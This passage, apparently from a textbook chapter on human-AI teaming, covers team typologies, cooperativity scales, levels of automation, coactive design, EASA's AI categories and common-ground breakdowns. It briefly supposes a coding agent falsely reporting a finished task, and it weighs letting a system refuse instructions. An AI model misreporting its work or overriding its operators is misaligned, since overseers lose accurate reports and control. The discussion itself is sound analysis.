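Researchers use "human-AI team" just as loosely. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) classified 54 experimental studies from 53 papers by how team members depended on one another, divided roles, shared leadership and communicated. Five types covered most of the studies.

| Type | Studies | How the members work |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI makes a recommendation, then one person decides |
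| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles work closely together |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person leads one AI in a back-and-forth task that needs both |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI perform the same role and share leadership |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members perform the same role and share leadership |

Definitions of human-AI teaming commonly require the partners to have unique capabilities and people to perceive the AI as a teammate. Hughes and Habli calculate that a strict reading would exclude 25 of the studies, or 46 per cent, because the assistants would count as tools and the members of the two equanimity types have interchangeable roles. They do not settle how strict the definition should be. Their classification also involved judgement, since one of them did the coding and had to adapt categories meant for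 human teams.

The differences affect which findings a designer can use. A hospital risk score resembles the assistant type, so an experiment on shared leadership in a video game is a poor guide to it. The most common set-up in the sample was one person and one AI playing a game. Hughes and Habli add that clear definitions matter for safety assurance, because engineers must know a system's scope before they can analyse its hazards.

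### Measuring perceived cooperativity

Another approach is to ask people how cooperative a machine seemed. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) based their Perceived Cooperativity Scale on eight characteristics of a good partner in joint activity, including observability, directability and knowledge of one's own limits. Respondents rate statements about a single interaction, such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve", from 1 to 6. The companion Teaming Perception Scale has nine items about the sense of being a team and what each partner contributed.

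The researchers tested the scales on 409 people in three studies:

- 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards, with a human and with two artificial agents.
- 182 online participants checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, some more helpful than others.
- 133 electric-car drivers rated Tesla's trip planner. They completed only the cooperativity scale, because the researchers judged that the planner had too little agency for a sense of teaming to arise.

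In the card game, average cooperativity ratings were 4.1 for the human, 3.7 for an agent with rules derived from human play and 2.4 for an agent that had learned its own, less predictable style, the order the researchers had predicted. The cooperativity scale, cut from 15 items to 14, was highly consistent, with an average Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how closely the items agree) of 0.93. A single underlying factor fitted most samples but fitted one chatbot version poorly. On the teaming scale, the items about the respondent's own contribution were much less consistent, with alphas as low as 0.37.

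The small gap between the human and the rule-based agent is hard to interpret because players learned which partner was human just before giving their ratings. Cooperativity also correlated strongly with perceived competence, at 0.74 on average, so people may partly have been rating skill. More fundamentally, Attig and colleagues designed the scales to measure experience, not outcomes, so a coding agent that falsely reported a finished task might score well until its partner found out.

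### What the answer changes for a designer

Many design requirements stay the same whether or not a machine can be a teammate. Suppose the software behind a ward's coloured risk ratings stops updating. The nurses need the display to show that the ratings are out of date, whether they think of the software as a teammate or a tool.

Whether a machine can be a teammate matters wherever a designer might rely on the machine's own commitment. If a machine cannot commit itself, a person or a mechanism has to ensure that each undertaking in the Basic Compact is met. On the ward, someone has to test that the warning appears, and someone has to be on duty to respond. The designer also has reason to leave out a name, a friendly persona or a phrase such as "I'll keep an eye on her", because these imply a commitment that the software cannot make.

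The two views may also lead to different decisions about authority. Someone who sees the system as a teammate might let it refuse an instruction, as Hart refused to give fluids to his dialysis patient. Those who see it as a tool might have it raise the same objection but leave the refusal to a nurse.

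## Dividing the work between people and machines

Function allocation is the engineering term for deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. One such decision is whether a machine may refuse an instruction. Older methods compare what people and machines can each do alone. Advocates of joint activity design developed it partly as a criticism of those methods.

### Fitts's list

In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. People were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work and calculating. Engineers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". It suggests that each task should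 go to whichever of the two does it better.

When two aircraft converge, for example, the rule has a computer calculate when they will be too close and the controller decide which one should turn. This is a reasonable first sketch, but the comparison between people and machines goes out of date quickly. Software now does much of the pattern recognition that Fitts assigned to people.

A more lasting problem is that, under the rule, the design counts as finished once every task is assigned. The controller still needs to know how old the radar data behind the calculation are, and the computer needs updated data if the controller has already turned one of the aircraft. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) quotes the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who observed that coordination problems vanish if one takes the assignment of tasks literally.

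### Levels of automation

Fitts's rule gives each task wholly to either people or machines. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described the options between these extremes in a three-page table. They were studying remotely operated underwater robots and did not think anyone could yet build a fully autonomous one, so they looked for ways to gain some of the benefits of autonomy without full autonomy. Most later writers use a condensed version of the table, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces and criticises.

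| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
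| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

A single level of automation describes some systems badly. A ward's risk-scoring system collects and weighs data automatically but leaves treatment entirely to the staff. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

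The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in US Air Force fighters, for example, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The National Academies committee notes that the system has saved lives but may make pilots complacent. The table gives approximate ratings for this system and for SMART, the route-planning software that US air traffic managers began using in 2026.

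| Stage | Ground collision avoidance | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: it reads the aircraft's position and speed and the terrain map | High: it gathers the data automatically |
| Analysing information | High: it predicts whether the aircraft will hit the ground | High: it predicts congestion |
| Choosing an action | About level 7: it decides when to pull up | About level 4: it recommends a route |
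| Carrying out the action | High: it flies the recovery | Low: people adopt the route and fly it |

The two systems are alike in the first two stages and very different in the last two, which a single number would not show. The rating of 7 is debatable. An alert pilot can override the recovery, which is closer to level 6, but an unconscious pilot cannot. The level therefore depends partly on the pilot's condition. It also depends on how much of the flight one counts, because the pilot does nearly all the flying and the software acts for only a few seconds.

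### The objection: machines do not simply replace people

Critics of function allocation first reject the idea that a machine can take over a task and leave everything else unchanged, which Klaus Christoffersen and David Woods called the substitution myth. A nurse who takes a patient's pulse by hand also sees that he is sweating and hears that he is confused. A sensor on his finger may measure his pulse more accurately, but it does not detect the sweating or confusion.

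Automating one task changes the tasks that remain. When a sensor monitors a patient, someone has to fit it, notice when it slips and decide whether a strange reading comes from the patient or the equipment. Someone also has to find another occasion to look at the patient. In a more abstract example from Johnson and colleagues' 2011 article, a computer that used to list options on request starts choosing one without being asked. The person has less work, but no longer sees the alternatives and has lost a chance to steer the choice.

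The work that automation leaves to people is often the hardest part. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt largely with industrial plants. She observed that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but leave them the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. Operators must also watch the automation and take over when it fails. Even a motivated person cannot keep effective attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Taking over is difficult too, because automation tends to fail in unusual conditions that demand more skill than normal running, and the operator has had less practice. As the automation improves, the cases left to the operator become rarer and more unusual.

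In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson and colleagues also object to the ten-level scale itself. They argue that the scale mixes different kinds of work, since choosing an action is part of the task while informing the person is part of working together. The levels also don't always run from less power to more. A seemingly subordinate computer that only lists options may largely determine the result if it filters the list and the person has no other way to learn what was possible.

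A machine's level on the scale also depends on how broadly the task is defined. The driverless cars that entered the Urban Challenge, a race run by the US defence research agency DARPA, were meant to complete a course without help, but none could have gone to a shop and bought groceries. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Sheridan and Verplank meant their table to describe a single decision, and Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken it.

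### The defence of levels

David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who study how automation affects its users, have defended levels of automation against the critics. The National Academies committee summarises their reply in four points. Levels clarify the vague term "semi-autonomous" by specifying the ways people and machines can share a function. They also let researchers test systematically how automation affects people's workload, performance and situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what comes next). A system can move between levels during work. Finally, designers have to decide how much to automate whether or not they use a scale.

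The second point has the most evidence. In simulated tasks, researchers varied which stages the automation handled and measured how people coped. The committee draws several general findings from this work, including the "lumberjack effect", named for the way a taller tree falls harder. More automation improves results while it works, but can make them worse when it fails, because people have come to depend on it. Endsley describes a related "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation leaves the people overseeing it less likely to have the information they need to take over. Automation also frees people to do other things, so their attention is often elsewhere when it fails.

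The committee concludes that AI is most useful, and least likely to leave people out of touch, when it helps them understand a situation. AI that handles an entire function, from gathering data to acting, carries the greatest risk. Intermediate levels of automation keep people better informed than full automation does, but generally don't eliminate the problem. Kaber and Endsley found in 2004 that the level of automation mainly affected situation awareness, while the share of time spent under automatic control mainly affected workload. Relieving a tired operator and keeping an operator informed may therefore require different design changes.

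The level of automation can change during work in two ways. In adaptive automation, the system changes the level, for example when it detects that the person's performance has dropped. In adaptable automation, the person changes it. A 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun, which the committee cites, found that adaptable systems generally did better on workload, performance and users' preferences, although few studies had compared the two. However, a person may be too busy to change the level when help would be most useful. A "playbook" is another way to keep the person in charge. The operator picks a "play", a named pattern of behaviour such as a search of a marked area, and the machine fills in the details. Studies found that playbooks reduced workload, including in situations the plays were not designed for.

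The committee's findings also include Bainbridge's ironies, so the two sides agree on much of the evidence. They disagree about what a scale is useful for. Johnson and colleagues write in their 2011 article that it is unclear what value levels have beyond labelling. This goes too far, because designers can learn from research organised by levels that people will struggle to recover when a machine that has handled a whole function fails.

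The critics are right, however, that a level of automation does not tell a designer what to put on the screen. Two systems that wait for approval before acting are both at level 5, even if one shows its data and reasoning and the other shows only a button. A system's level can also differ from how people use it. The sepsis alert in Hart's emergency room officially left every decision to the staff, but the charge nurse treated it as an order.

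### Coactive design

Coactive design is an attempt to answer the questions that the scale does not. Johnson, Bradshaw and their co-authors developed it mainly at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Pensacola. It applies the theory of joint activity to engineering, and its central idea is interdependence.

Johnson and colleagues define a party's capacity as everything it needs to do an activity competently by itself, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources such as time and battery charge. A party that lacks some of this is dependent. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships through which the parties manage their dependencies, and it takes two forms:

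- *Required* interdependence exists when the work cannot go ahead without help. A robot that can lift 50 pounds needs a partner to lift anything heavier.
- *Opportunistic* interdependence exists when help is optional but would make the work faster, safer or more reliable. A colleague who mentions that it has started to rain, or that she is running late, is giving help of this kind.

Function allocation deals mostly with required help, since it is based on who can do what. Johnson and colleagues suggest that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they manage opportunistic help. They present this as an observation from experience and do not measure it.

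Relying on a partner can create new needs. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to find a safe path also needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, adding a machine to remove one dependency usually creates others, and the designer has to trace those and any that follow from them.

Supporting these relationships requires observability, predictability and directability. Observability means that partners can see the relevant parts of each other's state and of what each knows about the task and surroundings. Predictability and directability mean the same as in the theory of joint activity, with directability covering suggestions and warnings as well as commands. For Johnson and colleagues, the aim is to provide enough of each to support the relationships the designer has chosen, not to maximise any of them, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

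A robot built by Terry Fong illustrates how to derive the design requirements. It could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. When it was unsure, it sent a picture of the obstacle to a person's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question, and if no answer came in time, it decided for itself. For this help to work, the person must be able to see the obstacle (observability), the answer must change what the robot does (directability), and the robot must reliably ask before it drives on (predictability). All three requirements follow from the decision to let a person interpret obstacles and would change with that decision.

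### An interdependence analysis for a search drone

An interdependence analysis table extends this reasoning to a whole task. The designer breaks the task into subtasks and lists the capacities each one needs. For each possible performer, the designer rates how well that performer could manage alone and how much the partner could help. The ratings use four colours, which have different meanings for the performer and the partner.

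| Colour | For the performer | For the supporting partner |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the subtask | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Can supply capacity that the performer must have |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Cannot help |

The drone, the operator and all the ratings in this example are invented. At dusk, a drone with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera searches a wooded hillside for a missing walker. The operator sits in a vehicle at the foot of the hill and sees the video half a second late.

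| Subtask | Capacity needed | Drone performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Drone supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose where to search | Knowledge of the walker's plans, the ground and the drone's range | Orange | Orange | Yellow | Yellow |
| Stay steady in gusts | Instant sensing and motor control | Green | Red | Red | Red |
| Avoid trees and cables | Detection of thin obstacles; quick reactions | Yellow | Yellow | Orange | Orange |
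| Notice warm shapes | Constant attention to the thermal image | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Judge whether a shape is the walker | Recognition of people in odd positions; a description of the walker | Orange | Orange | Yellow | Yellow |
| Return before the battery runs out | Estimates of charge and wind | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

The table shows where the designer has a choice. Only the software can keep the drone steady in gusts, because with a half-second delay the operator cannot help, so the developers have to make that software very reliable. The operator should choose where to search, using information the drone lacks, such as the walker telling her sister she was heading for the lake. The drone can then check that the area is within range. It is worth having both look for warm shapes, because the drone may miss someone beneath thick branches and the operator's attention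 will drift.

Once the designer has settled who does what, the interface requirements follow.

| Chosen arrangement | What the operator must see | What the operator must be able to predict | What the operator must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator chooses the area; drone checks its range | The ground within reach on the remaining charge | The order in which the drone will cover the area | The area and the order, including during the flight |
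| Drone avoids obstacles; operator helps | The obstacles that the drone has detected | Where it will stop or go around | The map, by adding a cable that the drone has missed |
| Both look for warm shapes | The thermal image, including shapes that the drone has dismissed | Which kinds of shape the drone will flag | The list of shapes to check |
| Operator judges each shape; drone helps | Both camera images and the location | Whether the drone will wait for an answer, and for how long | The drone's height and angle of view |
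| Drone returns; operator helps | The charge and the flying time left | When it will turn back | The landing place, if a closer clearing is safe |

The drone must also receive the operator's answer about a shape, and it needs a rule for what to do if the operator is on the radio and doesn't answer. Hovering uses up battery, but if the drone flies on, the walker may have moved by the time it returns. The designer could have it record the location, continue for one minute and then ask again, provided the operator knows the rule.

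Johnson and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis after every change, because a change to one subtask can affect others. Suppose the developers improve the drone's detector and decide to hide every shape that it rates as unlikely to be a person. The operator might then miss someone wrapped in a foil emergency blanket, even though one cell of the table appears to improve from yellow to green. The blanket hides much of the person's body heat, leaving a faint shape whose outline the operator might have recognised if the screen still showed it.

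### The evidence from a robotics competition

IHMC's researchers used coactive design in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, which DARPA held in 2013 to encourage development of disaster-response robots. Twenty-six teams qualified. Each remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, with a delay of at least 500 milliseconds, to cross rough ground, drive a vehicle, and connect a hose and open a valve. IHMC came first with 52 of 60 points, ahead of the runner-up's 39. Its robot still fell 12 times, and Johnson and colleagues attribute the score to the team's ability to recover from such problems.

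The team thought picking up the hose would be simple to automate, so they recorded a successful sequence of movements and had the robot replay it. The robot could not always position its hand correctly and could not check its own grip. The operator had previously checked the grip, but could not do so during the replay because it ran from start to finish without stopping. After many failures, the team let the operator step through the recording and preview each movement, but any error still meant abandoning the sequence and recording a new one. The final version also let the operator alter, repeat or skip a step.

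The team used 50 of these scripts in the competition's five hose runs. Only half ran without intervention, and eight failed to achieve their purpose, but the team recovered from all eight failures by retrying or using another method. Frequency of use would have been a poor guide to which controls to keep. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen and the rest by moving individual joints. Without the joint commands, the team would have failed three of the five runs.

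The analysis also saved effort. The team had only nine months to prepare, and the operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team did not build software to do it.

First place does not show that coactive design works better than other methods, because the competition compared whole teams, which differed in their software, programmers and operator skill. Nobody built the same robot both with and without interdependence analysis. The method's inventors reported the result themselves, and they concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it. They claim that it provides a repeatable procedure and criteria for judging a design. The failed script supports the narrower conclusion that an interdependence analysis can reveal in advance how automating a step will remove a check that a person was making. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio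 Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) extends the approach with a framework for designing human-machine teams that considers trust together with interdependence.

### Joint activity graphs

An interdependence table helps people design a system, but the machines cannot run it. Vignati, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Interdependence design principles in practice*, describe a structure that software can follow while the work is going on. They call it a joint activity graph. It defines an activity as

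G = (J, s, I, O, B)

where

- *J* is the set of smaller activities into which the activity divides, each with a graph of its own;
- *s* is a synthesis function, which combines the results of the smaller activities;
- *I* and *O* are the activity's inputs and outputs;
- *B* is the set of bindings, which record whose output supplies whose input.

In the drone example, checking a warm shape might divide into planning an approach, flying it, taking a picture and judging the picture. The synthesis function would be a logical "and", since the check succeeds only if all four parts do. A binding would connect the planned route to the flying, so the drone could not start an approach before someone had planned it.

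The bindings also help to decide who needs which information. Vignati and colleagues count information as relevant to an activity in progress if it matches one of that activity's inputs, or an input further back in the chain that supplies the activity. If a farmer tells the operator about a cable across the valley, that information should be passed to a drone already on its way, because obstacles are an input to planning and flying uses the resulting plan. If the designer had not made obstacles an input, the software would have had no basis for passing on the message and no way to use it.

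By design, the graph does not specify who is in the team or what strategy the team will follow. A separate program, the engine, tracks who is taking part in each activity and applies the strategy. If two drones start to check the same shape, the engine can detect the overlap and prompt them to decide which will go. It can also limit messages to the partners engaged in that part of the work, which reduces communication overhead.

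Vignati and colleagues tested the graphs in a version of capture the flag. Each team had flying drones and small ground units that could not move by themselves. The drones tried to carry the enemy's flag home. They could also place the ground units as mines and send an enemy drone back to its base by outnumbering it. Simulated teams had 5 to 23 machines, and teams of 5 and 6 also played with real hardware. All the teams used the same graph.

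The teams adapted in several ways that nobody had written out case by case. When the drones chasing the flag were knocked out, others detected that the job was unfilled and took it over. Drones also planned routes around enemies that only a distant teammate could see. But one drone that was carrying a mine switched to chasing the flag and repeatedly failed to pick it up because it was still holding the mine. The researchers concluded that designers must specify how a machine should finish or set aside one job before it starts another.

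Vignati and colleagues report that their teams did at least as well as centrally controlled teams, and coped better with lost communications and lost members. They give no scores, so the size and reliability of any advantage are unknown, and they describe no human players. The experiment shows that machines can use such a graph to coordinate with one another in a game. It did not test whether the graph would help a drone work with a tired operator on a hillside, although the engine is designed to let people accept, reject or counter its proposals through a screen.

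### How Europe's aviation regulator classifies AI

Regulators still need categories to decide how much evidence to require before a system may fly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its categories on the role left to the person. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, a guidance document published in March 2024, contains these categories. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

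| EASA level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B: human assistance | Helps the person to decide | Full |
| 2A: cooperation | Decides and acts within a division of tasks fixed in advance, under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B: collaboration | Decides and acts together with the person, and can adjust the division of tasks | Partial |
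| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts by itself, and alerts the person if necessary | Limited |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

Level 1 resembles the first three of the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described, since it distinguishes help with information from help with decisions. The division of Level 2 into cooperation and collaboration draws more on ideas about teamwork. In cooperation, the AI helps the person achieve their own goal, and they need not share an understanding of the situation. In collaboration, they pursue a shared goal, which requires them to share situation awareness, communicate, and change their strategy and division of tasks as they go.

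By these definitions, Merlin's system resembled Level 2A on the Rhode Island flight because it waited for the test pilot's approval before turning. It would be closer to Level 2B if the pilot and the system could agree in mid-flight that he would take over the radio while it planned a route around a storm. For that handover to be safe, the pilot would need to see which calls the system had already answered, and the system would need to register that he had accepted the task.

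## Common ground and shared situation awareness

A pilot and an AI system that trade tasks in mid-flight each depend on information that the other holds. Even well-trained human crews sharing a cockpit have this problem. Klein and colleagues describe a simulated flight in which researchers introduced a leak, based on a real event, in one wing's fuel tank. Such leaks are rare, and the crew suspected a broken gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make that wing lighter and change how the aircraft handled, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

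When the crew watched the video afterwards, the captain and the flight engineer blamed that "no". The first officer asked to see the exchange again and disagreed. The aircraft had been handling badly, and he had been so busy keeping it level that he lost track of the discussion. He assumed the other two knew about the leak, and he thought the captain was asking whether he could cope, which he could. In his view, the captain should have asked whether the aircraft was out of balance.

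### Four overlapping concepts

Researchers explain failures like this with four concepts that are easy to confuse.

| Concept | Meaning | On the simulated flight |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | One person's perception of the relevant cues, understanding of what they mean and projection of what comes next | The first officer felt the imbalance and took the leak to be real; the captain saw the gauge but doubted it |
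| Team or shared situation awareness | Partners perceive, understand and project similarly enough to coordinate | Missing: the captain and first officer explained the same reading differently |
| Shared mental models | Similar lasting knowledge of the task, the equipment and each other's roles | Probably present: pilots know that losing fuel from one wing unbalances an aircraft |
| Common ground | What partners share and know they share | Missing: the first officer wrongly believed that everyone knew about the leak |

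Mica Endsley set out the three parts of situation awareness as levels in 1995, and they help to show where a failure occurred. The captain succeeded at the first level by noticing the reading but failed at the second by misinterpreting it. His projection, the third level, was then bound to be wrong too, because a crew that blames the gauge does not expect to run short of fuel.

Lou and colleagues, who summarise research on team situation awareness, note that how much awareness partners must share depends on how closely their tasks are connected. The flight engineer didn't need to feel every movement of the controls, but he did need to know that the aircraft was pulling to one side.

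Shared mental models come from training, briefings and earlier work together, and partners bring them to each new task. They guide what people look for and what they expect a colleague to need. The National Academies committee defines mental models more broadly, to include a person's perception of the current state, which makes them hard to distinguish from situation awareness. Separating lasting knowledge from current awareness is useful because gaps in each call for different remedies. More training in how fuel affects balance would not have made the captain aware of what the first officer could feel through the controls.

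A crew can also have common ground without team situation awareness, or the reverse. If the captain had privately concluded that the leak was real, he and the first officer would have understood the situation in the same way, but the captain might still have spent several minutes gathering proof for a colleague who needed none. If all three had instead agreed aloud that the gauge was broken, they would have had common ground, because each knew what the others believed, but they would all have been wrong about the fuel. A researcher who measures only whether teammates agree cannot tell such a crew from a well-informed one.

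### The parts and upkeep of common ground

Klein and colleagues follow Clark in dividing common ground into three parts. *Initial common ground* is what the partners bring with them, including general knowledge, the conventions of the job, and what they know of each other's training and habits. *Public events so far* are the events in the activity that all the partners know about, including those that rule out later options, such as a surgeon cutting out tissue that cannot be put back. The *current state of the activity* is the scene in front of the partners, together with any display or object that represents it, such as the pieces on a chessboard.

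A partner may have two of these parts and lack the third. A relief pilot who enters the cockpit halfway across an ocean knows the same airline procedures as the crew and can read the instruments. But unless told, the pilot will not know that the crew has already tried to reset a faulty pump and made the fault worse.

Partners most need to know each other's roles, skills and goals, and the routines the team can carry out. Klein and colleagues add *stance*, meaning how tired, rushed or preoccupied someone is. The captain and flight engineer misjudged the first officer's stance when they assumed he was following their conversation. Partners don't have to think alike. People with different backgrounds may need more effort to understand each other, but reconciling their views can improve the result.

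Because common ground is always wearing away, Klein and colleagues treat it as a process and list six activities that support it:

1. *Preparing.* Partners agree on the facts and on routines before they start, for example who will handle the radio in an emergency.
2. *Sustaining.* They add reminders and clarifications, which also give others a chance to challenge an assumption.
3. *Updating.* They tell a colleague what changed while that colleague was away or busy.
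4. *Monitoring.* They watch each other for signs that common ground is failing. A relay runner waiting for the baton may start more slowly on seeing that the incoming runner is tired.
5. *Detecting anomalies.* They notice events that make no sense if everyone knows what they are supposed to know.
6. *Repairing.* They find out what each of them believes and correct it.

The crew with the fuel leak had trouble keeping their common ground up to date. Nobody told the first officer that the others doubted the gauge, and he did not tell them that the aircraft was pulling to one side. They did not fill these gaps until the debriefing.

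Partners can't do all of this for every remark, so they need a standard for when to stop. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, propose the *grounding criterion*, which is met when speaker and listener both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Two friends chatting may be content with a nod, while two people negotiating a contract will go over the wording. "Are you having any trouble?" would do as a courtesy between pilots, but it was not enough to establish whether an aircraft was losing fuel.

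### The fundamental common ground breakdown

In Klein and colleagues' view, no procedure can prevent every loss of common ground. The incidents they studied had several causes. Some teams had little experience of working together or were looking at different data. Others did not know the reason for an order, were unaware of a colleague's workload, or unexpectedly lost contact. One further cause, confusion over who knows what, recurred so often that they named it the *fundamental common ground breakdown*:

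1. A believes that B knows something.
2. B does not know it, and does not know that he is supposed to.
3. B therefore does not ask about it.
4. A takes B's silence as confirmation that B knows.

The second step makes the error hard to catch because B doesn't realise that he is missing something, so he doesn't ask the question that would clear up the misunderstanding. A keeps interpreting B's actions according to the false belief and finds increasingly elaborate explanations for anything odd, until an event surprises them both. Klein and colleagues say that even then, A's first thought is usually that B must be stupid or crazy.

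An office mix-up shows the steps. Gary had given a talk in Scotland and arranged for his colleague Dave to repeat it in Vienna. He asked an associate, Veronica, to send Dave the presentation. By "presentation" Gary meant everything he had used, including an audience exercise, but the exercise was in a separate text file and Veronica sent only the slides. Dave did not know the exercise materials existed, so he never asked for them. Gary discovered the problem the day before Dave was due to leave, when he was surprised to find Dave still preparing material.

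On the simulated flight, the first officer was A and the captain was B. The captain's question did not reveal that he doubted the leak, and the "no" he received also fit the question as the first officer had understood it. Clark and Brennan regard a fitting reply as excellent evidence of understanding in ordinary conversation. But it is not good evidence when the same reply would fit two different interpretations, as a bare yes or no often does.

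The breakdown can also spread through a larger organisation, as it did on a real flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami. An airline dispatcher had filed the flight plan and was responsible for warning the crew of dangerous weather. After take-off he noticed a line of thunderstorms ahead and warned the captain, who agreed to a new route. The air traffic control centre then handling the flight approved it. The dispatcher had about 30 other aircraft to look after, so he considered the matter closed and turned to them.

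As the flight moved on, a controller at a second control centre took over, rejected the new route and put the aircraft back on the original one. The captain accepted this because he assumed the controller knew about the storms. But the controller was concentrating on north-south traffic along Florida's east coast and did not have complete weather data for the area that worried the captain. The original route trapped the aircraft south of the storms, where it circled and waited for a gap. As fuel ran low, the crew decided to fly through the weather to Miami, the only usable airfield in the area.

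The captain and the controller each misread the other's silence. The controller didn't mention storms, so the captain assumed the controller had taken them into account. The captain accepted the old route without protest, which gave the controller no reason to doubt it. The dispatcher could have explained why he had changed the route, but he didn't know that anyone had reopened the question.

A partner can also leave a joint activity without telling the others, who continue to believe that the Basic Compact is in force and take the silence as confirmation. Klein and colleagues count this as another form of the same breakdown.

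Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation normally look for positive signs of understanding, such as an acknowledgement, a relevant reply or steady attention, rather than relying on silence. Asking recipients to report what they have understood would give the senders of messages similar evidence, but Klein and colleagues doubt how well this works in general. Veronica would probably have described the file she was sending only if she had been unsure about it, and then she would simply have asked. Klein and colleagues think Gary would have done better to explain his purpose, which was for Dave to run the same session in Vienna. Explaining the purpose might also have worked in the air, because a controller who received the reason along with the new route could have weighed the storms against the traffic.

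### When one partner is a machine

In a simulator study by Nadine Sarter and David Woods (2000), which Klein and colleagues retell, pilots preparing to land on one runway programmed the cockpit automation with several altitude limits for the descent. Air traffic control then moved the landing to the parallel runway. When the pilots entered the change, the automation accepted it but deleted the altitude limits, which still applied. The only sign of the deletion was that two indications disappeared from the displays.

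A human co-pilot would have known that the limits had nothing to do with the choice of runway. Of the 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what the automation had done, 12 noticed at some point but could not correct the descent before the aircraft broke a limit, and only two recovered in time. The automation in that study is decades old, but any system that silently discards an earlier instruction can cause the same error.

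Common ground between a person and a machine can break down in either direction. In the invented example that follows, software in a chemical plant's control room recommends how far to open a valve. The software has no beliefs about the operator, so saying that it "assumes" something means only that its designers made its next action depend on that thing being true.

| Step | The operator assumes that the software has detected a sensor fault | The software is built to assume that the operator has read an alert |
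|---|---|---|
| A credits B with knowledge | The operator knows that a pressure sensor is sticking and thinks the software has stopped using it | The software shows a temperature alert and records it as read when someone clears the screen |
| B lacks the knowledge | The false reading is within the normal range, so the software treats it as valid | The operator, who is on the telephone, cleared six alerts at once without reading them |
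| B does not ask | Nothing triggers a request to check the sensor | The operator does not know that there is anything to ask about |
| A takes silence as confirmation | The operator sees an ordinary recommendation with no warning and concludes that the software has allowed for the fault | No objection arrives within two minutes, so the software proceeds to the next step |

In the first case, the operator may open a valve because of a false pressure reading. In the second, the plant may continue heating despite a record that a person knew about it. That record could also mislead an investigator, who might blame the operator for ignoring a warning she never took in.

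People have many ways to repair such misunderstandings as they arise. In an exchange that Clark and Brennan quote, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "Have a car?", he says "Yeah", and she then answers no. Her question shows him which words she was unsure of, so he can confirm them with a single word. Speakers also correct themselves without being prompted, pause until a listener looks up, and raise their pitch at the end of a phrase to check whether the other person has recognised what they mean.

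A conventional alarm can do little more than repeat itself or get louder. It cannot tell which part of the message the operator missed, or whether the operator disagrees or has left the room. In 2004 Klein and colleagues wrote that few artificial agents were designed to read their operators' signals in any depth, and that such devices could not recognise how busy or tired an operator was. Operators also lose a way to repair misunderstandings, because imagining how they would react themselves is a poor guide to what software will do.

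Agents that run on language models have narrowed part of this gap, since they can ask what an instruction means, rephrase an answer and retract a mistake. But a partner must first notice that something needs correcting, and the clue often lies outside the conversation, in a colleague's face or in an aircraft that does not fly straight. Even when a message is clear, the recipient may not use it, as happened among Khatua and colleagues' coding agents.

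### Objections from the operating theatre

Some researchers doubt that common ground explains much at all. Koschmann and LeBaron (2003), in *Reconsidering Common Ground*, found Clark's theory so difficult to apply to a recorded operation that they called common ground a confusing metaphor and advised researchers to describe joint activity without it. Two other papers analyse the same exchange and make the difficulty easier to see: Koschmann, Goodwin and colleagues (2001), in *Dissecting Common Ground*, and Koschmann, LeBaron and colleagues (2011), in *Can you see the cystic artery yet?*

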